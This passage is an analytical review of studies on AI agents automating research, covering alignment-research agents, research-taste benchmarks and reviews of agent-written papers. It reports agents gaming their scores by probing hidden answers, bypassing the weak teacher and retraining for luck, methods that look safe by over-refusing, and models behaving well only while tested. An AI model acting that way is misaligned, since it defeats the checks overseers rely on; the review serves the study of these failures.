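Zou and colleagues also sorted the ideas into families of methods. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2 to 8% during RL, while measures of variety in method changed by 18 to 29%. This may explain why Si and colleagues' penalty on shared words achieved so little, since a model can describe the same method in many different words.

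A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. The weakest of three verifiers ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, and the model trained with it drew 49.1% of its ideas from one family. With the best verifier, which was right 83% of the time, that share rose to 62.5%. If one family works better on average, a more accurate reward pushes the model towards it more consistently.

Their remedy adjusts each idea's reward for the usual success of its family:

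adjusted reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, φ is how far the family's usual reward lies above or below that of other families (in standard deviations), and β sets the strength of the correction. If s is 0.1 and β is 0.5, an idea from a family one standard deviation above average loses 0.05. The best idea in each family keeps its full reward, so the correction mainly lowers the rewards of near-copies of a good idea.

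They tested the trained model on a working recommender system, software that chooses what to show customers. The model's first suggestion worked 68% of the time without the correction and 69% with it. With three suggestions, the figures were 79% and 83%. First suggestions from GPT-5.5 worked 31% of the time, and those from human experts worked 32% of the time. These tests used real runs, so they are good evidence that training can make a small model much better at proposing improvements to one kind of system. Nearly all of the advantage came from parts of the training other than the correction, and those parts may be hard to repeat in fields without such detailed histories.

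### Agents on an open safety problem

Tests of agents that search without changing their own weights can show how much a capable model achieves with a good metric, but not whether training improves research skill. Anthropic has tested such agents on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion weights and the strong student four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

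PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running their own experiments and sharing findings and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only 112 hours, and because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

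Each agent had started with a different, loosely described research direction. When agents weren't given these directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and their best score was lower. So ideas can become less varied even without training.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and code. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse on code.

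### Ten more problems, with tighter checks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

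The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the agent's method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% on each scores 30%.

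The agents never saw the test questions or any part of a further benchmark. Another copy of Claude checked the agents' code before training. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and grades its behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and selected methods improved behaviour in almost all of the Petri tests. These last two results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

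The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the problems, but they couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, the best of many attempts, with an average of 20% for six researchers, but it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison with people as a direct one.

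In a fairer test of research direction, 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and the agents returned to similar methods within about 20 attempts. In the earlier study, different starting directions had helped a lot. A good choice of direction may matter less when the published literature already points to methods that work, as it did for many of these ten problems.

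### Tuning to the test

The earlier agents found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Some recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

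Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these supplied a method they reported. In 26 cases, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Honest searches benefit from luck too. A benchmark with 200 questions measures a score near 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 9 points too high by chance. Using several benchmarks reduces this effect, but only a fresh test removes it.

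A single benchmark also gives agents too narrow a target. When one team worked only on a benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others for the same problem, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on one benchmark for harmful requests, and on average their winning methods brought almost no improvement on the other benchmarks.

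Even with several benchmarks, pursuing the highest score may not be worthwhile. On Petri's deception scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, while the top-ranked method reduced it only to 5.7. On hidden instructions, the middle method improved the score by nearly as much as the top-ranked one. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on only these two problems, so the pattern may not be general.

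Some methods scored well on the metric without achieving what it was meant to measure. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a run on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too much, while the best acceptable version scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this problem and added a check for excessive refusals.

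Their check for general abilities was less sensitive. On a test of following instructions, all ten reported methods lowered the model's score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company that wanted to make a model safer without making it less useful would need a larger test.

### From small models to large ones

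Cheap experiments require small models, but companies want improvements for large ones. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas worked at a larger scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models but improved Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. It needed the student to have clear initial preferences between replies, and Sonnet 4's were too weak as measured. They suspect a better way of asking about them would have helped, but they didn't try one.

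The methods in the later study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though even these were small by commercial standards. Searching on small models could also discard ideas that might work best on large ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that approaches using RL mostly failed on their small models, perhaps because the models weren't capable enough.

A company can avoid this problem by experimenting on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimizing for the same Petri audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how close it came. Experimenting on a large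 model also allows far fewer attempts per day, and each costs more, so each choice of experiment matters more.

### Judgement before the first experiment

People made many research decisions before any of these agents started work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues decided that learning from a weak teacher was an important problem. They chose models small enough to train in under two hours and far enough apart in ability to leave room for improvement. They also chose chat replies for the main task, because agents had found too many shortcuts in mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it.

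The agents still chose methods, designed quick tests of uncertain assumptions, and worked out why experiments had failed. They did better when they were free to plan their own work than when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. This is evidence of skill at choosing the next experiment, but none of these agents had to decide which problem was worth defining a metric for.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that an automated researcher may not need taste if it tries enough different ideas. This is plausible when each attempt takes an hour or two and a program scores it, but much less so when a project uses a thousand chips for a month, because the company can't afford to try every plausible idea. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, the agents have made the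 taste needed to propose ideas less scarce and the taste needed to design evaluations more valuable.

### Does automation favour research that is easy to score?

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up research on making AI more capable much more than research on making it safe. A company can test a model's coding or mathematics, but some of the properties it wants from a safe system, such as willingness to accept correction, are hard even to define. A model that recognises a safety test may also behave well only while the test lasts, whereas it can't produce a working program by pretending.

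Models have faked high performance on capability benchmarks, for example by copying solutions from project histories, so Lermen goes too far in suggesting that they can't. But a company can usually find out whether new code works by using it, whereas it may not discover a rare safety failure until the failure does serious harm.

The two Anthropic studies are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. They show that agents can make progress on some safety problems quickly and cheaply, and that many of the improvements also appear on tests the agents never saw. Solving the weak-teacher problem could also help with research that has no score. If a strong model could learn reliably from a weaker supervisor, people's imperfect judgements of research might be enough to train a model with better judgement than their own. The failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests that this is still some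 way off.

Both studies, however, used safety problems that already had a score or for which the researchers could build one, so they can't show that automation will help as much with other safety problems. Neither study tested the same agents on a safety problem and a capability problem with equal budgets, which would test Lermen's claim more directly.

The same bias can arise within capability research. Zou and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where changing the training objective often raises the score at once. Modelling several interests for each customer may help less at first but more after further work. A model rewarded for immediate improvement would learn to make the first kind of change more often.

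Chen and colleagues share part of Lermen's concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Safety might then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. The difference would be smaller for capabilities that also take days to test, such as carrying out a long research project.

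## Tests of research judgement, and whether it improves without direct training

Experiments can supply a reward only after someone has decided what to measure, and nobody has a good measure of how well a research problem was chosen. A company could do without one if research judgement improved as a by-product of training on skills that are easier to score.

In a discussion that Steve Newman recounts in *When Decades Become Days*, Eli Lifland argued that large coding projects require fuzzy judgement, because a model has to decide how to approach the project and notice when it is on the wrong track. AI companies are working hard to train models for such projects, and Lifland expects the judgement these models acquire to carry over to the subjective work they now do badly. Ryan Greenblatt appealed to the same kind of generalisation in his reply to Lambert. Newman adds that if the judgement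 doesn't carry over, it will take longer to build an AI that can do all of AI research, and then more work to make that AI good at anything else.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they get to practise. As evidence, he cites one supplier's account of how companies make progress, in which an engineer spends a week building each new training environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would have better demonstrations of broad generalisation by now if RL produced it. He also distinguishes text about a task from a record of someone doing it. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion, but training that rewards good-sounding advice won't produce a model that wins.

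Reed mainly disputes the claim that AIs that have automated AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else. He accepts that companies are deliberately training models for coding and AI research, so he would expect progress there too. Rising scores on AI research tasks are therefore consistent with both his view and Lifland's. The two differ over skills that models haven't been trained in. If Lifland is right, judgement in those skills should improve along with coding ability, whereas Reed's argument implies that models will stay uneven until companies find a way for them to practise each skill.

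### Directing experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well models choose and interpret experiments. The model under test acts as the researcher, reading about a problem and writing a description of an experiment. A separate coding agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, then runs the experiment and reports the numbers. The researcher model may not write code, and the coding agent may not make research decisions or suggest what to do next. A third model rejects descriptions that leave such decisions open. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

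There are eight tasks. In the published example, the task is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The coding agent trains a small network on the selection, and the score is the network's average prediction error over the nine languages. Each language counts equally, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to find out how strictly to filter the pages and how many times it can repeat the Zulu ones before repetition stops helping.

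Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who directed the same coding agent with the same budget. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two researchers needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

If the expert reaches a certain prediction error after 30 GPU-hours and a model reaches it after 15, the model's multiplier is 2. If a weaker model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 0.1.

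This comparison stops working when a model is far from the expert's level. If the model beats the expert's best score, for example, the ratio measures how soon it passed that score but not how much it improved afterward. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in time (GPT-4, the experts, or Claude Opus 5), then convert the result into a multiplier relative to the experts. If a model is twice as efficient as Opus 5, and Opus 5 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2.4.

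| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
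| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Among models in their standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval that lies entirely above the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The human standard is demanding because it uses the best attempt on each task. The experts' runs also cost about 32 times as much as Opus 5.5's ($9,123, mostly for salaries, against $282).

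Separating the researcher from the coder doesn't seem to have distorted the result. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were separated.

The human experts with the best runs still showed better judgement in one respect. They first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

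### Two trends from the same runs

From 2023 until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. A statistical test dates the change to the release of GPT-5.2. The faster rate still appears under many changes to the method, including comparing every model directly with the experts.

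Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the final scores so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. On this scale, performance has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break in the trend.

Both trends can be true because research usually gets harder as it goes on. Suppose the expert's score rises by 0.1 each time compute doubles, from 0.7 after 5 GPU-hours to 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. An older model scores 0.7 after 40 GPU-hours. The expert reached that score after 5, so the model's compute multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125. A newer model scores 0.9 after 40 GPU-hours, which took the expert 20, so its multiplier is 0.5. The final score has risen by 29%, while the compute multiplier has quadrupled.

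The measured results show the same flattening. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the relative score rose by 0.48 and the compute multiplier quadrupled. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by only 0.13, while the compute multiplier became 2.7 times as high. Steady percentage growth also adds more to higher scores. Growth of 5% a month adds 0.01 to a score of 0.2 and 0.05 to a score of 1.0.

Some or all of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve, where small gains in score save a lot of computing. It needn't mean that companies found a new way to train research taste that month. However, the test for a break in final scores also peaked at GPT-5.2. That result was not significant (p = 0.12), but with eight tasks the test could easily have missed a modest break.

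Which trend to use depends on the question. A company short of chips cares how much computing each result takes, and forecasts such as the AI Futures model need a multiplier on experiments. The final scores, where the best model is 14% ahead, are the better measure of whether AIs are finding much better solutions than people.

### Judgement or optimising a score?

Jaffe and Sherburn themselves point out that a model could do well on TasteVal by being good at raising scores. Every task has a clear score that is quick to obtain, and they think progress has come mainly from what they call "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. The idea comes from Manish Shetty's work at METR, where he and Tom Cunningham found similar progress on many tests of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

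To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature. It classified each solution as tuning a known recipe, combining published parts, modifying a part or inventing one. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, as 20% of their solutions tuned a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. The tasks may not require invention within 40 GPU-hours, so this is weak evidence that models lack an ability that people have.

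In another experiment, on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that hidden data would determine their score, but not how, and removed the examples they could normally test on. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

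Deciding how to measure progress is part of research judgement, and the newer model seems better at it. The multipliers roughly halved, which suggests that much of the models' success depends on the clean score, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, so the results don't show whether their performance would have dropped less.

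Good judgement should also help a model foresee results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs, given a description of each experiment and the earlier results from the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continued, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. The multiplier is growing much faster, doubling every three months, so better foresight is unlikely to be the only reason for the higher multipliers. Persistence may also contribute, since 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their chosen solution after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

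None of the tasks tests whether a model can find a problem worth working on, and this matters when the results go into a forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose test design Kokotajlo and Lifland had supported, put their measured rate into the AI Futures model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the part they did. That is close to assuming that Lifland is right about transfer.

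### Predicting which papers will matter

In an earlier test, *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure strategic taste, which is the choice of which problems to work on. They distinguish it from tactical taste, the choice of how to work on them, which is what TasteVal measures. Their measure of strategic taste was citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, on the theory that other researchers quickly adopt work that helps them.

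Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers on RL for language models from early 2024 and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking, as chess federations rank players from the results of their games. A model's taste score was the correlation between its ranking and the real one.

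Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, and no better than some weaker open models. Telling them more about each method hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read a paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues treat that score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. They conclude that current models weren't superhuman, but they had no human scores for comparison, so they did not claim that the models were worse than people.

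This failure is compatible with GPT-5.4's later score of 81.6% on Tong and colleagues' citation pairs. Those pairs had wide gaps in citations, and the model could read the abstracts, including any results. The 38 papers in TastyBench all came from one narrow area, where the differences are subtler and luck probably matters more. Every model that Mahajan and colleagues name came out before TasteVal's break in December 2025, so their result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also acknowledge that a low correlation could mean that citation velocity is a bad measure of taste.

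One reader of TastyBench proposed a test that depends less on popularity. It would involve asking a model how to beat a published defence against attacks on AI systems, then comparing its answer with the attack that later worked. The model's training data would have to end just after researchers published the defence. The test would give no credit for a different attack that nobody had tried.

### Claude's next step against the researcher's

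Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares next steps proposed by Claude models with those its researchers took in real work. The data come from sessions between January and March 2026 in which the researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

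*Anthropic recursive self improvement*, a wiki page that summarises the results, gives the number of such moments as 129. The judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the step from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

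The 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than Anthropic's staff. These were moments at which the person was known to have gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. If the same rates held for all decisions, and every decision were either a detour or a strong move, Mythos Preview's step would win more than half the time overall only if the share of detours exceeded

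(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.64 − 0.20) ≈ 68%

Few researchers can be on the wrong track two-thirds of the time, at least at a successful company.

The comparison was also uneven because the judge was told where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have led to a worse detour. The judge also came from the same family as the models being tested, so it may favour the same kinds of plans.

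The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the selection of cases and the judge's biases affected both models. With 129 moments, the gain is about twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The gain suggests that newer Claude models are better at recognising unpromising directions, which is one of the skills Lifland expects coding projects to teach. It could also mean that newer models write proposals that Claude finds more convincing. Running a random sample of the proposed steps would help separate these explanations, and most steps would take hours or days.

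### Better designs, weaker questions

Political science is useful for testing transfer because AI companies have less reason to train models on it than on AI research. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times and could read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of the subject and the adviser in the title.

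Graders then compared the proposals with shortened versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were doctoral students who didn't know his work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Early models typically compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though such states differ in many other ways. Almost every leading model released since January 2026 has beaten him more often than not, according to both the human and the AI graders. These models look for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule treats similar people or places differently. However, the graders usually judged the models' questions to be substantially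 less valuable than his.

The comparison of designs somewhat favours the models. Snyder wrote many of his papers decades ago, before some of the methods available to recent models were developed, and he had to make each design work with real data. A proposal can describe a natural experiment that looks perfect but turns out to have too few cases. Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that the ratings of AI-written ideas fell sharply once researchers had carried them out, and the same might happen with these designs.

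The result on questions is harder to interpret, because Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be something a model could learn to aim for. People might even value a question partly because a person asked it.

Graders can prefer one side on average and still disagree about individual pairs. Suppose two graders each independently prefer Snyder's question 70% of the time. They will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs by chance alone. Their verdicts would show that Snyder's questions are better received overall, but not which of a model's own questions deserve a reward, which is a serious obstacle to training. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark reached an estimated 77% agreement among safety researchers, but only because its cases were selected for agreement.

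Hall and Myers describe TasteVal as evidence about how well AI can direct its own research, but its problems are fixed, so it doesn't fully support that description. The two tests agree quite well. Models have become good at working out how to answer a question when someone else has set it, or when its quality doesn't affect the score. Neither test provides any evidence that they have become equally good at choosing the question.

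### Where the gains could have come from

The leading companies don't disclose what tasks they train their models on. Jaffe and Sherburn think the companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the measured trend would be a by-product of general progress. The tasks in TasteVal are new and unpublished, so no model can have memorised the solutions. But a company that wanted its models to do AI research could have trained them for months on very similar tasks, using measured results as the reward.

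The compute multiplier rises closely with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to measure general ability. This would happen if taste came from larger models and better pretraining, or if coding practice improved everything at once. It would also happen if companies had added research tasks to their training while everything else was improving.

Some of the improvement may come from newer models thinking for longer when they are used, rather than from training in judgement. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when Jaffe and Sherburn changed its reasoning setting from low to medium, with the same weights. They also made the model write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to predict results, set conditions for stopping an experiment, and read more widely. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus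 5 at its highest ordinary setting, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

The political science designs are the best evidence for transfer in these tests, because they improved at about the same time as TasteVal's scores, in a field far from coding. But the improvement may not be transfer, since the models had read a large literature on natural experiments in pretraining, and companies buy expert training data in many fields. The weaker questions fit Reed's argument that models improve where they can practise against a signal, and also Lifland's, if judgement about problems takes longer to develop than judgement about methods.

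A company could separate these explanations by training copies of one base model with equal computing power. One copy would be trained only on coding, another on both coding and research tasks, and both would get the same time to think when tested. If the coding copy gained as much as the other on TasteVal and on choosing questions, transfer would be the better explanation. Giving a larger base model the same training would show how much scale adds. Outsiders can run this experiment on small open models, but only the companies can run it on the models whose scores have risen most.

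## Tests of whole research projects

TasteVal sets the problem and supplies the score, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model outperformed human experts under those conditions. A researcher running a whole project must also decide such things as what would count as an answer, how much evidence is enough, and when to give up on an approach, while keeping track of the deadline and budget.

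Whole projects are hard to grade. Some developers, including the AI Scientist's, have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different kind of grading, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

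The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and keeps it working). It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. Its deadline was originally five days and was extended to six. The agent could check its spending and the time at any point, and it could delegate work to other AI agents (subagents). It could also get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

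One question was whether developers can adjust each of a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The other was about neural networks that make predictions from tables. Kirgis and colleagues describe the second run in enough detail for readers to follow its main decisions.

### A run that gave up too early

These networks, such as TabPFN, read a table of examples with known answers and predict the answers for new rows without retraining. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict which patients will need to come back. If the hospital starts to receive different kinds of patients, the predictions may get worse, and nobody will notice until the true outcomes arrive months later. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy falls but stays silent when the data change harmlessly, such as when the hospital starts recording weight in pounds. The alarm also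 had to use a property specific to this type of network.

The agent's survey of earlier work impressed the authors, and its first ideas resembled their own. It considered six approaches but rejected them all within fourteen hours, after small tests in which it created the changes in the data artificially.

Small tests often miss ideas that work. Suppose two of the six approaches were sound, and each test independently had a 40% chance of detecting a sound one. The agent would then reject both 36% of the time (0.6²). If the chance of detection were 80%, it would reject both only 4% of the time.

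The agent had more than 100 hours left but never went back to looking for a new approach. Instead, it changed the goal, arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could beat more general methods, and wrote a paper around that negative result. Much of its later work was careful. It traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing directory. When a check on a second network seemed to reverse its main finding, it re-examined the statistics and found an error. But six small tests could not establish the conclusion it was defending.

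An AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that the network's internals offered no advantage. This was also the main objection of Viet Nguyen, the author who later graded the paper. Answering it required trying a seventh approach or testing one of the first six properly, but the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims instead. Ten rounds of review and revision each ended in "weak reject". The agent also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting an early draft.

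The agent declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. After the extension, it submitted a final draft with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports spending of $1,130 and $1,235 in the two runs.

The run on personality traits went wrong in a similar way. The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. David Africa, one of that paper's authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The authors rejected both papers:

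| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for table networks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Nguyen found one respectable result in the second paper, a general-purpose alarm that beat two published methods on artificial changes in data. It scored 0.76 on that test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.60 on real changes, and the agent had not compared it with the published methods on real changes.

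### How much weight two rejections can bear

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence because they show the same mistakes in both runs. Also, neither paper was close to acceptance.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes researchers known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews, along with logs and code where the original paper is already public. The reviews are more credible because the AI reviewers, which had no stake in the original papers, found many of the same faults.

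The two main runs used only Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol made one clear improvement by finding a data set with a real change in it. But its experiments were again too small, and it produced no new idea. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

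Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. They were far too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw.

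### Rediscovering a training method

The shadow evaluations relied on opinions about a paper, whereas Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a score to beat. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents had to invent a better method for further training a language model than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

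The result is the share of the human improvement that an agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the other methods could also have used the extra time. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the share fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying techniques already available to Sol.

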